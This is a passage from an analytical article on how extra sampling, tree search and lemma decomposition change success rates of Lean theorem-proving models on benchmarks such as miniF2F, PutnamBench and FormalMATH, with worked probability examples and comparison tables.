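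There are fewer PutnamBench figures for the same provers. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 22 problems at 32 attempts and 47 at 1,024, which more than doubled its score, a gain of 3.7 percentage points, and removed 4% of its failures. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 43 at 32 attempts. In a mode that revises its failed proofs, it solved 57 at 32 attempts and 86 at 184, a gain of 4.3 percentage points from less than six times as many attempts. On miniF2F, that mode gained 2.2 percentage points from a 32-fold increase in attempts.

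Comparisons between rows are less reliable than comparisons along a row. *OProver* reports that the larger Goedel-Prover-V2 scored 85.8% on miniF2F at pass@32 in a new run, against 88.1% in the model's own paper, and 5.0% on PutnamBench, against 6.4%. The two teams used different versions of Lean, and they may also have started from different theorem statements, because corrected releases of miniF2F exist. The 2.3-point gap on miniF2F is larger than the model's gain from its last eightfold increase in attempts.

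Such measurements on Lean go back at least to 2024, when Brown and colleagues gave two Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, 10,000 attempts at each of the 130 graded exercises in the miniF2F test set. With one attempt per theorem, both models solved fewer than GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models available, but with enough attempts both passed GPT-4o's single-attempt score. The smaller model solved more of these fairly easy theorems than the larger one for any given amount of computation. On competitive programming problems, the larger model almost always solved more for the same computation.

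### Applied mathematics, where the gains keep growing

*CAM-Bench* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 778 textbook exercises in optimisation, numerical linear algebra and numerical analysis. Many depend on definitions and results from the surrounding chapter, which the benchmark supplies. The exercises contain 1,000 statements to prove in all, sometimes several to an exercise, and a model gets credit for an exercise only if it proves every statement in it. Five general-purpose models from spring 2026 scored as follows.

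| Model | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 | k = 16 | k = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1% | 7.1% | 9.5% | 12.5% | 15.4% | 19.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5.8% | 8.5% | 10.4% | 12.9% | 16.2% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0% | 8.9% | 12.3% | 14.3% | 17.0% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.0% | 3.6% | 5.5% | 8.0% | 10.6% | 11.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 2.3% |

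All the models except Kimi solve three to four times as many exercises at k = 32 as at k = 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6's gain per doubling of k grows from 1.9 points for the first doubling to 3.9 for the last, whereas OProver's gains on ProofNet shrank. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks first at every k up to 16 but third at k = 32.

Kimi's eightfold improvement is the least meaningful in the table, despite appearing to be the largest, because it may amount to only seven more solved exercises. Its percentages don't fit a total of 778 exercises, but they do fit 1, 2 and 8 solved out of 356.

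Calling these numbers pass@k is problematic. Long and colleagues describe the attempts as independent in one place, but in their account of the solver, each statement gets up to 32 turns, and after a failed turn the model sees Lean's error messages and tries again. The solver's results therefore measure the chance of success within k turns of one repair session. Later turns have more information than earlier ones, which could well explain why the gains don't shrink.

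The rule that a model must prove every statement in an exercise has the same effect. Suppose an exercise has two statements, and the model has the same small chance p of proving each one per turn. After k turns on each, the chance of having proved both is (1 − (1 − p)^k)², which is about (kp)² while kp is small. Doubling k then roughly quadruples the chance of success, whereas it would only double the chance for a single statement. However, this can affect at most 222 of the 778 exercises, because there are only 1,000 statements in total.

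Long and colleagues also gave two agent systems, M2F and Aristotle, up to eight hours on each of 200 randomly chosen exercises. Both systems write auxiliary lemmas and respond to Lean's feedback as they work, so time is the natural way to limit them.

| Time limit | Solved by M2F, of 200 | Solved by Aristotle, of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 102 | 37 |
| 1 hour | 119 | 72 |
| 2 hours | 134 | 98 |
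| 4 hours | 142 | 116 |
| 8 hours | 143 | 125 |

On the same set of exercises, the last doubling of time let M2F solve one more and Aristotle nine more, so whether the benchmark looks saturated depends on the system being tested. Aristotle solved about as many exercises in two hours as M2F did in the first half hour, and some of those it solved later were ones M2F had solved early.

### Counting successes on each problem

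Benchmark averages give only indirect evidence of which problems produce a gain. Counting how often a model succeeds on each problem is a better test. Brown and colleagues did this for mathematics in ordinary language, with Llama 3 8B making 10,000 attempts at each of 128 grade-school word problems from GSM8K.

| Share of attempts that were correct | Problems |
|---|---|
| 75% to 100% | 84 |
| 25% to 75% | 29 |
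| 10% to 25% | 10 |
| below 10% | 5 |

Even a problem at the bottom of the 10% to 25% band has a 97% chance of being solved within 32 attempts. Sampling beyond that is nearly useless on this set, because only the five problems in the last row can still raise pass@k much, and one of them has a wrong reference answer.

The same model solved 82.9% of 128 harder problems from the MATH collection after 100 attempts and 98.4% after 10,000. It first solved about 20 problems, nearly a sixth of the set, between attempts 100 and 10,000. The model thus kept solving more of the harder problems at budgets where it solved almost no more of the easier ones, as the theory predicts for problems with success rates between 0.01% and 1%.

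The model could have guessed the final number, since the scoring didn't check the reasoning. Brown and colleagues read 105 of the reasoning traces behind correct GSM8K answers and judged over 90% of them to be sound. Among the hardest problems, 11 of 15 traces were sound, and three of the other four were for the problem with the wrong reference answer. Guessing probably plays a small part on GSM8K, but they didn't report the same check for MATH.

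Counts like these are harder to find for Lean theorems. OProver's evaluation made 64 attempts per theorem, so the counts must exist, but the paper reports averages by benchmark. The nearest substitute is a comparison in *Pythagoras-Prover* of its own two models and the two sizes of Goedel-Prover-V2 on miniF2F. All four provers solved 203 of the 244 theorems, none solved 22, and some but not all solved the other 19. Theorems that were hard for one prover were also largely hard for the others. Pythagoras-Prover's larger model solved eight that the larger Goedel-Prover-V2 missed, and the reverse happened once. Half of the 22 unsolved theorems are from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

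The finding that no model proved any of the 22 theorems holds only for that budget. With 2,048 attempts, the larger Pythagoras-Prover model leaves 17 theorems unsolved, so it must prove at least five of the 22.

### When the model's own failures define "hard"

Defining hard theorems as those the prover failed to prove makes the measured gains misleading, because some failures are bad luck.

Suppose a prover has a 10% chance of proving each of 100 theorems on each attempt. After eight attempts per theorem, it will have proved about 57 and missed about 43. If a researcher labels those 43 "hard" and the rest "easy", then gives the prover eight more attempts, it will prove about 24 of the hard ones. The cumulative success rate rises from 0% to 57% on the "hard" group and stays at 100% on the "easy" group. The two groups are equally difficult for the prover, but extra sampling appears to help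 only the "hard" one.

Labelling theorems easy or hard by a prover's past results reflects real differences but exaggerates them. In the previous section's example, success rates averaged 10% and varied widely between theorems. By the result of Meir and colleagues on what remains after repeated failures, the theorems missed in the first eight attempts have an average success rate of 3.8%, so they are harder than average. Still, the prover would solve about 22% of them with eight fresh attempts, and the 0% they start from is partly an artefact of how they were chosen. Selection also makes theorems look easier than they are. In the same example, a theorem solved on the first attempt has only a 25% chance of being solved on a second.

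A simple fix is to label the theorems with one batch of attempts and measure the gain on a separate batch, starting again from k = 1. In the example with 100 identical theorems, both groups would then score about 57% at pass@8 and 81% at pass@16, and the false difference would disappear.

Other definitions of difficulty don't depend on the model's own attempts. *EconProver* (2025) sorts miniF2F by source, with contest problems from the IMO, AIME and AMC in one group and algebra and number theory exercises from MATH in the other. It found that letting the model reason at length before writing a proof helps mainly on the contest problems, while a direct proof attempt is often enough for the exercises. This result concerns the length of attempts rather than their number, but the same grouping would work equally well for sampling. The grouping is imperfect because some contest problems are easy,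 particularly in Lean, where a single tactic can sometimes finish a problem that takes a person ten minutes.

*FVSpec* (2026) turns property-based tests, which check that a program has a stated property on many generated inputs, into Lean theorems, and labels each theorem easy or hard using a small Claude model's prediction of whether an agent could prove it. Three stronger models then solved on average 70% of a sample labelled easy and 49% of a sample labelled hard. Luck in the three models' attempts can't have produced that gap, because the labels came from a different model without access to those attempts. But the labels are a crude measure of difficulty, since the three models still solved about half of the theorems labelled hard.

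### Benchmarks that differ in more than difficulty

A second weakness of all the comparisons between benchmarks is that miniF2F and PutnamBench differ in subject, in how much of Mathlib a proof needs and in how long the statements have been public, as well as in difficulty.

The pass@32 scores in *OProver* show that the relative difficulty of two benchmarks depends on what a prover has learned. The 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2 scored higher than the larger version of Goedel-Prover-V2 on ProofNet's textbook theorems (30.5% to 22.0%) but lower on PutnamBench (3.3% to 5.0%). A difference in sampling gains between ProofNet and PutnamBench may therefore reflect subject as much as difficulty.

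CAM-Bench is hard partly because models struggle with Lean's library. An AI grader accepted the five models' ordinary-language proofs for 70% to 84% of the exercises, but none of the models got past 20% in Lean. Long and colleagues found that 73% of failed proofs involved trouble with the library, such as citing lemmas that don't exist or needing results that nobody has added yet. Another attempt may get a lemma's name right, but if the lemma is missing, the model would have to prove it, which is possible in principle. Extra samples should therefore help differently with these failures than with a Putnam problem where the model can't find a way to begin, even if both theorems start from the same p.

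The miniF2F problems have been public for years, so models may also have seen some of them, or similar problems, during training. The Pythagoras-Prover team tested for this by rewriting each miniF2F statement, changing names, numbers and sometimes structure. Every prover they tried lost accuracy, and their best model fell from 89.8% to 85.0%. Some rewritten statements could be harder, so memorization may not explain the whole drop. Any memorization would raise miniF2F's starting score and leave fewer theorems for extra attempts to prove.

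A cleaner design would vary difficulty within one kind of theorem. *Lean Meets Theoretical Computer Science* (2025) does this with problems about Busy Beaver machines, which are very small computing machines chosen for how long they can run before stopping. The number of states sets the difficulty, and the theorems are otherwise much the same. However, the paper reports only pass@16 for this experiment, so the results show how scores change with difficulty with 16 attempts, but not how the gain from further attempts changes with difficulty.

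## Sampling each proof step or lemma separately

A model can have a tiny single-attempt success rate p on a theorem either because it has almost no chance of finding the one idea the proof depends on, or because the proof is long, even if the model is decent at every step. Sampling whole proofs does equally badly in both cases, because one wrong tactic makes the attempt fail and the next attempt starts from scratch. A prover that samples and checks one step at a time keeps the steps that worked, which helps enormously when the proof is long but hardly at all when the difficulty is finding the key idea.

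### One search from start to finish

Best-first search is a standard way to sample step by step. It keeps a list of proof states, each a set of goals that remain, and works through the list like this:

1. Take the state with the highest score. At the start, the only state is the theorem itself.
2. Have the model write several tactics for that state.
3. Run each tactic in Lean. A tactic that causes an error is a dead end, and one that leaves no goals completes the proof. Any other tactic produces a new state.
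4. Score the new states, add them to the list and go back to step 1, until a proof turns up or the budget runs out.

For the theorem ab ≤ 1 from the first section, the model might write three tactics at the start. Lean rejects the first, `linarith`. It accepts the second, `rw [mul_comm]`, which swaps the factors so that the goal becomes ba ≤ 1. It also accepts the third, which starts the actual proof by adding the fact that (a − b)² is never negative. Both new states go on the list, and Lean's response doesn't show that the swapped goal is no closer to a proof. If the search picks that goal and the model swaps the factors again, the result is the original theorem. *HunyuanProver* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2024) removes such repeats by comparing the text of each new state with the earlier ones.

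The search samples tactics next from the state with the highest score. In *BFS-Prover*, Xin, Xi and colleagues (2025) compute a state's score by summing the log-probabilities the model assigned to the tactics on the path to it and dividing by L^α, where L is the number of tactics on the path and α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0, every further step lowers the score. A state four tactics deep, each with probability 0.5, scores −2.77, while a state one tactic deep with probability 0.1 scores −2.30, so the search goes back to the shallow state. With α = 1, the score is the average per step, so the deep state scores −0.69 against the shallow state's −2.30, and the search continues from the deep state.

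### What retries are worth

Suppose a proof has L steps and the model writes a working tactic for step t with probability p_t. One whole-proof attempt succeeds with probability p_1 × p_2 × … × p_L. If the prover can try each step K times, step t goes through with probability 1 − (1 − p_t)^K, which is the pass@k formula for a single tactic. The whole proof then succeeds with probability

[1 − (1 − p_1)^K] × [1 − (1 − p_2)^K] × … × [1 − (1 − p_L)^K].

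If each step of a 20-step proof has a 50% chance of success, a single attempt at the whole proof succeeds about one time in a million. With eight tries per step, each step fails only one time in 256, and the proof succeeds about 92% of the time. Sampling whole proofs would take 2.7 million attempts to reach the same success rate.

The table compares this proof with three others. The last two columns allow the same total number of tactics, eight for each proof step.

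| Proof | One whole attempt | Eight whole attempts | Eight tries at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps, 50% each | 0.0001% | 0.0008% | 92% |
| 10 steps, 50% each | 0.1% | 0.8% | 96% |
| 3 steps, 50% each | 12.5% | 66% | 99% |
| 1 step, 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

The ten-step proof and the one-step proof have almost the same p, so their pass@k curves for whole proofs are nearly identical. Retrying single steps raises the ten-step proof's success rate to 96% but doesn't help the one-step proof. So a low pass@32 doesn't show whether step-by-step search would help.

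Retrying individual steps helps little on the three-step proof. It saves some tactics, but with an ordinary budget of 32 whole-proof attempts, at least one already succeeds 98.6% of the time.

Proof length matters much less when each step can be retried. Doubling the proof from 20 steps to 40 takes just one more try per step, nine instead of eight, to keep the success rate at 92%. Without retries, the same doubling lowers the chance of success from about one in a million to about one in a trillion.

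Real proofs probably have steps of uneven difficulty. Suppose 19 steps each have a 95% chance of success per try and one has a 1% chance. Eight tries per step give the proof a 7.7% chance of success, a modest improvement over the 3.0% from eight attempts at the whole proof. Eight tries are far more than the easy steps need, but the hard step would need 69 to reach a 50% chance.

The obvious remedy is to let steps share their tries. *Direct Optimization of Generators for Search in Automated Theorem Proving* (Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) covers both equal quotas for each step and a common budget. The difference can be large. With 60 tactics for the 20-step proof, a quota of three per step gives a 7% chance of success, while a shared budget gives over 99%. The proof takes only 40 tactics on average, and steps that succeed quickly leave more tries for the others.

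### What the formula leaves out

Both versions assume that a failed tactic uses up one try and does no other harm. That is true when Lean rejects the tactic. A valid but useless tactic is worse because it adds a new state to the list, and the search may try many tactics below that state before it comes back.

Ousherovitch and Tewari calculate this effect for a simple case in which every miss uses up κ tactics before the search returns to the right state. This reduces a budget of N tactics to an effective budget of L + (N − L)/κ. For the 20-step proof with 160 tactics and κ = 10, the effective budget is 34, and the chance of success drops from nearly 100% to about 20%.

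According to the HunyuanProver paper, the prover in plain best-first search visits each state once and draws a fixed number of tactics there. If none of them leads anywhere, the prover doesn't sample that state again, so the search can lose the right path for good. Suppose each miss at a step carries a 10% risk of this. A step with a 50% success rate per attempt then succeeds at most 91% of the time, however large the budget. Three such steps in a row succeed 75% of the time, and twenty succeed 15% of the time. Starting again can make up for this, since 32 fresh searches at 15% each would almost certainly include a success. This is why step provers run many searches on the same theorem, and why they too have a pass@k curve.

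The formula also underestimates the chance of success, because it follows only one proof. Most theorems have several proofs, and a tactic that departs from one may be a step in another. For example, the theorem ab ≤ 1 has both a four-line proof and a one-line proof with `nlinarith`.

The formula also leaves out the choice of which state to work on next. Xin and colleagues contrast proofs with chess and Go, where a game ends in a win or a loss. A proof attempt can go on indefinitely without succeeding or failing, so a partial proof gives little evidence of whether it will succeed. The model's own probabilities are a poor substitute for that evidence because they measure how natural a tactic looks.

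Some provers therefore use a second model, called a critic, that is trained to judge states. HunyuanProver's critic estimates how many steps remain. It first places the number in the lower or upper half of the range from 1 to 64, then in a quarter, and so on, because a rough estimate is easier to get right than an exact one. With the same number of searches, the critic raised HunyuanProver's score on miniF2F from 64.8% to 68.4%, or nine more theorems, and the prover found more long proofs. A different critic raised the score of InternLM2.5-StepProver, another 7-billion-parameter step prover, from 59.4% to 65.9%.

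Xin and colleagues note that a critic roughly doubles the number of model calls. Doubling the number of searches would require about as many calls, and in their tests on miniF2F each doubling added only about 1.2 points. The models differ, but judging states better looks like the better use of those calls.

Errors in choosing tactics also add up over longer proofs. In *Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works*, Sonoda, Akiyama and Uezato (2026) analyse a prover that always takes the tactic with the highest estimated chance of leading to a proof. If those estimates are off by at most ε, the prover's success rate falls short of the best possible rate by at most 2ε times the average number of calls to Lean per theorem. With an error of one percentage point, the shortfall could reach 40 points when the average is 20 calls, but no more than 6 when it is three. These are upper limits, and they apply to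 a prover that never backtracks, so a real search should fall short by less.

### Training a model for search

Researchers usually train step provers on human proofs, raising the probability of every tactic in them with equal weight. That suits a prover with one try. With eight tries per step, raising a step from 50% to 60% gains almost nothing, while raising a step from 1% to 2% nearly doubles its chance of going through. Ousherovitch and Tewari derive the weight that each step should get when it has K tries:

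K × p × (1 − p)^(K−1) / [1 − (1 − p)^K].

For K = 1 the weight is always 1, which is ordinary training. For K = 8 the weight is 0.97 for a step with 1% probability, 0.83 for one with 5% and 0.03 for one with 50%. This shifts training toward tactics that the search would otherwise miss.

They tested this in September 2026 on a 7-billion-parameter model and 458 theorems from Mathlib, with a budget of 256 tactics per theorem. They compared a version with ordinary training, one with the quota weights above, and a set of versions whose weights they derived separately for each search strategy. The table shows the share of theorems proved.

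| Strategy | What it does next | Ordinary training | Weights for that strategy | Quota weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | starts again after an error | 21.2% | 26.6% | 25.1% |
| Best-first | takes the highest-scoring state anywhere | 23.8% | 25.1% | 26.9% |
| Depth-first | goes deeper, and steps back after a failure | 19.2% | 20.7% | 23.6% |
| Randomised depth-first | jumps back to a random earlier state | 20.7% | 23.6% | 25.3% |
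| Value-guided depth-first | jumps back, favouring high-scoring states | 21.2% | 23.8% | 24.5% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | balances high scores against rarely visited states | 20.3% | 22.5% | 25.1% |

Both kinds of weights beat ordinary training under all six strategies, although neither difference was statistically significant for best-first search. The quota weights don't depend on the search strategy, so one model could serve all six, and it did best in five.

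With ordinary training, best-first search proved 12 more theorems than independent attempts with the same 256 tactics, but three of the other tree searches proved fewer. After the researchers trained for search, the best result with best-first search was one theorem ahead of the best with independent attempts. This is expected from the arithmetic, because the human proofs of all 458 theorems have between two and five steps. The study therefore provides no evidence about long proofs, where retrying steps should matter most.

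In a second experiment, they varied the budget and trained a separate model for each one. As the budget rose from 16 to 256 tactics, the gain over ordinary training grew from 2.0 to 4.2 points for independent attempts and from 4.4 to 6.9 points for best-first search. An increase is expected because the mismatch between ordinary training and search should grow with the number of tries. But the evidence is thin, since the error margins overlap and the comparison at 256 tactics covers only about 410 of the theorems, because the rest didn't finish in time.

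In another test on short proofs, tree search proved fewer theorems than independent attempts. Rango is a step prover for Coq, an older proof checker that works much like Lean. It writes a tactic, has Coq check it, continues if the tactic is valid and starts a new attempt at the first error. *Rango* (Thompson, Saavedra and colleagues, 2024) compared this method with best-first search on 500 theorems from software projects, with ten minutes for each. The independent attempts proved 150 theorems. Best-first search, with four tactics per state, proved 142 or 125, depending on how it generated tactics.

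The gap between 150 and 142 could easily be chance, but the result does rule out a large advantage for tree search on these theorems. Proof length is a likely reason. Rango's success rate falls sharply as the human proof gets longer, and the proofs it found were short, averaging 4.5 tactics on the theorems that two rival tools also proved.

### FormalMATH-Lite, where tree search gained more

*FormalMATH* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared step-by-step and whole-proof provers across a wide range of sampling budgets. Its benchmark has 5,560 Lean statements, from school olympiads to undergraduate courses. Running thousands of attempts on all of them would have taken too much compute, so the comparison used a subset of 425, FormalMATH-Lite, with 359 high-school problems and 66 undergraduate ones. One whole-proof prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, had solved about half of these with a small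 budget, such as 32 attempts, and had failed to solve the rest.

For tree search, the researchers ran up to 32 separate best-first searches per problem. Each search could visit up to 100 states and sampled 32 tactics at each one.

| Step-by-step prover | 1 search | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFS-Prover | 27.1% | 34.0% | 37.6% | 41.8% | 45.9% |
| InternLM2.5-StepProver | 7.9% | 15.8% | 20.0% | 22.7% | 25.7% |
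| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | 4.9% | 10.3% | 12.2% | 15.0% | 17.4% |

The whole-proof provers made up to 3,200 attempts per problem.

| Whole-proof prover | 32 attempts | 128 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 3,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STP | 48.6% | 50.4% | 51.5% | 52.0% | 52.6% | 53.2% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | 48.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% | 49.7% | 50.1% | 50.4% |
| Goedel-Prover | 46.7% | 48.0% | 48.7% | 49.0% | 49.2% | 49.4% |
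| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT | 40.4% | 42.1% | 44.2% | 45.1% | 46.1% | 46.8% |

BFS-Prover gained 18.8 points, or about 80 problems, from 32 times as many searches, while STP gained 4.6 points, or about 20 problems, from 100 times as many samples. BFS-Prover was still gaining roughly four points with each of the last two doublings, but its final score, after up to 102,400 tactics per problem, was below STP's score at 32 attempts.

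Yu and colleagues conclude that extra sampling brings limited gains in formal proving. They argue that flawed reasoning in ordinary-language mathematics can still reach the right answer, whereas a single misplaced tactic invalidates a whole Lean proof, making additional samples ineffective. Tree search should be less brittle, but they judge that current versions require too much computation to be practical.

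STP's curve is flat because few of the 425 problems have a per-attempt success rate between about 0.02% and 2%, the range where going from 32 to 3,200 attempts helps most. Brittleness does lower the success rate, but that only means the gains take more attempts, so it doesn't explain a flat curve.

On all 5,560 FormalMATH statements, a single BFS-Prover search solved 11.1%, slightly more than the 10.2% that DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL solved with 32 whole-proof attempts. On FormalMATH-Lite, with the same budgets, BFS-Prover solved 27.1% and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL solved 48.0%. The order reversed largely because half of the smaller set consists of problems the DeepSeek model had already solved.

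The two sets of scores allow a rough estimate of how much each prover had left to solve. Assume the two halves of FormalMATH-Lite are random draws from the problems the DeepSeek model had and hadn't solved, which is only approximately true because the researchers also balanced the subjects. BFS-Prover's first search then solved about 47% of the DeepSeek model's successes and 7% of its failures. STP, which builds on an earlier DeepSeek prover, solved about 92% and 5% with 32 attempts. BFS-Prover still had about half of the easier problems left to solve, while STP had almost none. This alone could explain much of the difference between BFS-Prover's 18.8-point gain and STP's 4.6-point gain.

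Proof length may again be part of the explanation. Yu and colleagues found that provers often replace a multi-step argument with a single call to a powerful tactic such as `aesop`, which searches for a proof automatically. If the solvable problems mostly have proofs of one or two tactics, there are few steps to retry.

The experiment also didn't test the per-step formula, because it varied only the number of searches and kept the number of tactics per state at 32. With 32 samples, a tactic with a 10% chance per sample turns up at least once 97% of the time, so the extra searches mainly offered a fresh start after a bad turn and more chances at rare tactics. The results show that repeating a search helps, but not whether 8 or 128 tactics per state would have been better than 32.

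### How many tactics per step

Step provers differ greatly in width, the number of tactics per state. GPT-f used 32, and HyperTree Proof Search (2022) used up to 48. Three later provers, each with about 7 billion parameters, compare as follows on miniF2F.

| Prover | Searches | Tactics per state | States per search | Most tactics per theorem | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2.5-StepProver, with critic | 256 | 32 | 600 | 4.9 million | 65.9% |
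| HunyuanProver, with critic | 600 | 8 | 400 | 1.9 million | 68.4% |
| BFS-Prover | 2,048 | 2 | 600 | 2.5 million | 70.8% |

The score rises as the width falls, but the three models were trained differently, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of width. Xin and colleagues kept BFS-Prover's width at 2 and varied only the number of searches. Going from 64 searches to 2,048 raised the score from 65.0% to 70.8%, and each doubling added nearly the same amount.

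A search of width 2 can work if it is restarted many times. At 50% per tactic, two tries give each step a 75% chance, so a single search finds a 20-step proof only 0.3% of the time. But 2,048 independent searches at that rate would almost certainly include a success. A narrow search also puts fewer useless states on the list and goes deeper for the same number of tactics.

Gloeckle, Rozière and colleagues, in *Temperature-scaled large language models for Lean proofstep prediction*, trained models of three sizes on proofs from Lean's library and ran best-first search with ten minutes per theorem. They varied the search width (the number of tactics per state) on 200 theorems, and also varied the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. The 7-billion-parameter model did best at 64 tactics per state at every temperature they tried. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had no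 clear optimum, with similar results from 64 to 384 tactics.

There is an optimal width because the search has a time limit, and each extra tactic tried at one state leaves less time to explore other states and search deeper. The small model writes tactics faster and gets more of them wrong, so a large width takes less time and helps more. With only 200 theorems, each score is uncertain by about 3.5 points either way, so the optimum at 64 is also uncertain. The test doesn't show whether BFS-Prover's width of 2 was a good choice, because the test used library theorems instead of competition problems and ran one search per theorem instead of thousands.

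Gloeckle and colleagues also tested longer time limits on a separate benchmark of 2,000 library theorems. Doubling the limit from 10 to 20 minutes raised the share proved by 1.8 percentage points for the small model, 2.2 for the middle one and 4.2 for the largest, which has 13 billion parameters. The largest model is the slowest, so it had searched the least in the first ten minutes. In longer runs, from 150 to 4,800 seconds, the gain per doubling stayed roughly constant, much as it did for BFS-Prover when the number of searches doubled.

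### Lemmas instead of tactics

A prover can also sample proofs of whole lemmas instead of single steps. It first writes a plan, which consists of a list of lemmas and a proof of the theorem that assumes them. It then tries to prove each lemma separately and keeps the proofs that work. Suppose a theorem needs 14 lemmas and the model proves each of them in 30% of its attempts. The chance of proving all 14 with one attempt each is about one in 21 million, but with 16 attempts per lemma it is about 95%.

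Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Goedel-Code-Prover*, apply this to proofs that computer programs meet their specifications. The proofs their 8-billion-parameter model found average 14 lemmas and 154 lines, and the longest has 680 lines.

A false lemma in the plan can make the main theorem easy to prove, but the lemma itself can't be proved. Lean therefore verifies that the lemmas imply the goal, and a testing tool tries each lemma on up to 1,000 random inputs to look for a counterexample. Lean rejected between 45% and 59% of the proposed plans, depending on the benchmark, and between 32% and 46% of runs produced at least one lemma that failed the random tests.

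Plans that pass are scored on how much they simplify the problem, with difficulty measured by the number of logical and program operators in a statement. In one example from the paper, a plan splits a theorem with 18 operators into lemmas with 7 and 8. The score depends mostly on the hardest lemma, so here it is at most 1 − 8/18, or 0.56. The prover keeps splitting whichever open statement has the most operators, for up to 128 rounds or until it has 32 open lemmas. It then works on the lemmas one by one, using Lean's error messages to revise failed proofs.

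On 427 tasks from three benchmarks, this method proved 62.0%. The best of the other provers, BFS-Prover-V2, proved 23.8% with 128 attempts per task. On the largest benchmark, Verina, with 189 tasks, Goedel-Code-Prover's score depends strongly on the number of complete runs:

| Independent runs per task | 1 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks proved | 29.1% | 46.0% | 57.1% | 68.8% |

The last 12 runs solved about 22 more tasks, nearly as many per run as the previous ten. Each run starts with a new plan, so a task that is too hard with one set of lemmas can be manageable with another.

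Li and colleagues, by contrast, tested plain sampling, with up to 1,024 attempts per task for BFS-Prover-V2 and for Goedel-Prover-V2, which writes whole proofs. Both models' success rates levelled off well before that limit on all three benchmarks. The paper treats this as a weakness of whole-proof generation, but BFS-Prover-V2 is a tree-search prover, so step-by-step search was evidently not enough to prevent it. Both models were trained mainly on mathematics, and proofs about programs need different tactics and lemmas that no library contains. Some of the tasks are also impossible, since the random tests found counterexamples to 47 of the 427 statements.

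The researchers acknowledge that the budgets were far from equal. One run of Goedel-Code-Prover can make more than 4,000 model calls within its 30-minute limit, so 32 runs can use over 100,000, compared with 1,024 attempts for the others. Nobody has measured what 100,000 plain samples would achieve on these tasks, though the flat curves suggest they would add little.

Testing one model both ways gives better evidence for decomposition. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI with no special training for this task, proved 20.1% of Verina by writing whole proofs and 44.9% when it planned lemmas first. This comparison also gives the lemma method more calls, but it removes the difference in training. Goedel-Code-Prover reaches 68.8%, and its lead over GPT-OSS-120B comes from training on plans and lemma proofs.

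This way of scoring plans doesn't carry over to mathematics. When Li and colleagues applied it to human-written lemma decompositions, it gave positive scores for 9 of 14 theorems about program correctness but for none of the 10 from Mathlib, which include Lagrange's theorem on the sizes of subgroups. A good mathematical lemma is often no shorter than the theorem it helps to prove, so a prover for mathematics needs another way to tell useful plans from useless ones.

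## Why extra samples sometimes find nothing new

On the program proofs described above, BFS-Prover-V2 and Goedel-Prover-V2 saturated well before 1,024 attempts per task, meaning that more samples hardly raised the number of problems solved. The curve goes flat because the theorems that remain have p close to zero. A saturated prover often writes the same failed proof again and again, but these repeats don't cause the plateau. Every attempt starts from the same model and prompt, with no access to earlier attempts, so a repeat can't lower the next attempt's chance of success. If 90% of the attempts at a theorem reproduce one wrong proof, p can still be as high as 10%.

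When extra samples prove nothing new, the results suggest that the remaining theorems have a per-attempt success probability p close to zero, but how close depends on the number of attempts. Suppose 200 theorems are unsolved after 32 attempts each, and 32 more attempts per theorem prove none of them. If every theorem had p = 0.1%, the second batch would prove about six on average, and the chance of proving none would be about 0.2%. If every theorem had p = 0.01%, the chance of proving none would be 53%, so an unsuccessful second batch doesn't rule out gains from a much larger budget.

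### A prover that stopped at 42 theorems

In *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers*, Burton (2026) found a stretch where extra samples found nothing new on miniF2F. The model was DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, a 7-billion-parameter prover that writes whole proofs. Its developers trained it on example proofs, then with reinforcement learning, which makes the kinds of proofs that pass Lean's check more likely. Burton compared ordinary sampling with a fixed schedule that forced different attempts to open with different tactics.

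| Theorems solved, of 244 | 16 attempts | 32 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt every time | 38 | 42 | 42 |
| Schedule of openings | 55 | 58 | 60 |

The schedule has 15 openings, one empty and 14 short pieces of Lean such as `simp`, `intros`, `norm_num` or `nlinarith`. The model must continue from the opening it gets. After the fifteenth attempt, the schedule repeats the openings with an added comment, such as a suggestion to simplify first.

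A tactic begins with its name, and according to *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), that first token determines the strategy that follows and constrains the subgoals. Burton counted the opening tactics in the ordinary 64-attempt run. For 120 of the 244 theorems, every attempt opened with the same tactic, and no theorem got more than seven different ones. Attempts stopped at the first success, so some of the 120 are theorems that the model proved almost at once, but at least 78 are among the 202 that it never proved.

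Paraphrasing the instruction didn't help. With 16 attempts, the model solved 38 theorems with paraphrased instructions, the same number as with no change, and only 25 with meaningless comments added. It solved 48 with hints in ordinary language and no forced tactic. In about seven of every eight new proofs from the full schedule, the model had to add real tactics of its own after the opening, so the gain doesn't come mainly from tactics like `simp` completing the proof alone.

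The schedule helped on easy theorems. Burton graded difficulty by counting how many of four runs of two other provers had solved each theorem. At 16 attempts, the schedule's net gain was 17 theorems, 15 of which had been solved by at least three of those runs. On the 117 theorems that none of the four runs had solved, the schedule did no better than ordinary sampling, even with 64 attempts.

Other models got little or nothing from it:

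- DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-Base, the version before any proof-specific fine-tuning, proved nothing with or without the schedule.
- DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, also trained by reinforcement learning, went from 126 theorems to 127. It did prove three that no ordinary run of any model had solved, two of them olympiad problems. That is the only sign of a benefit on hard theorems, and three is very few.
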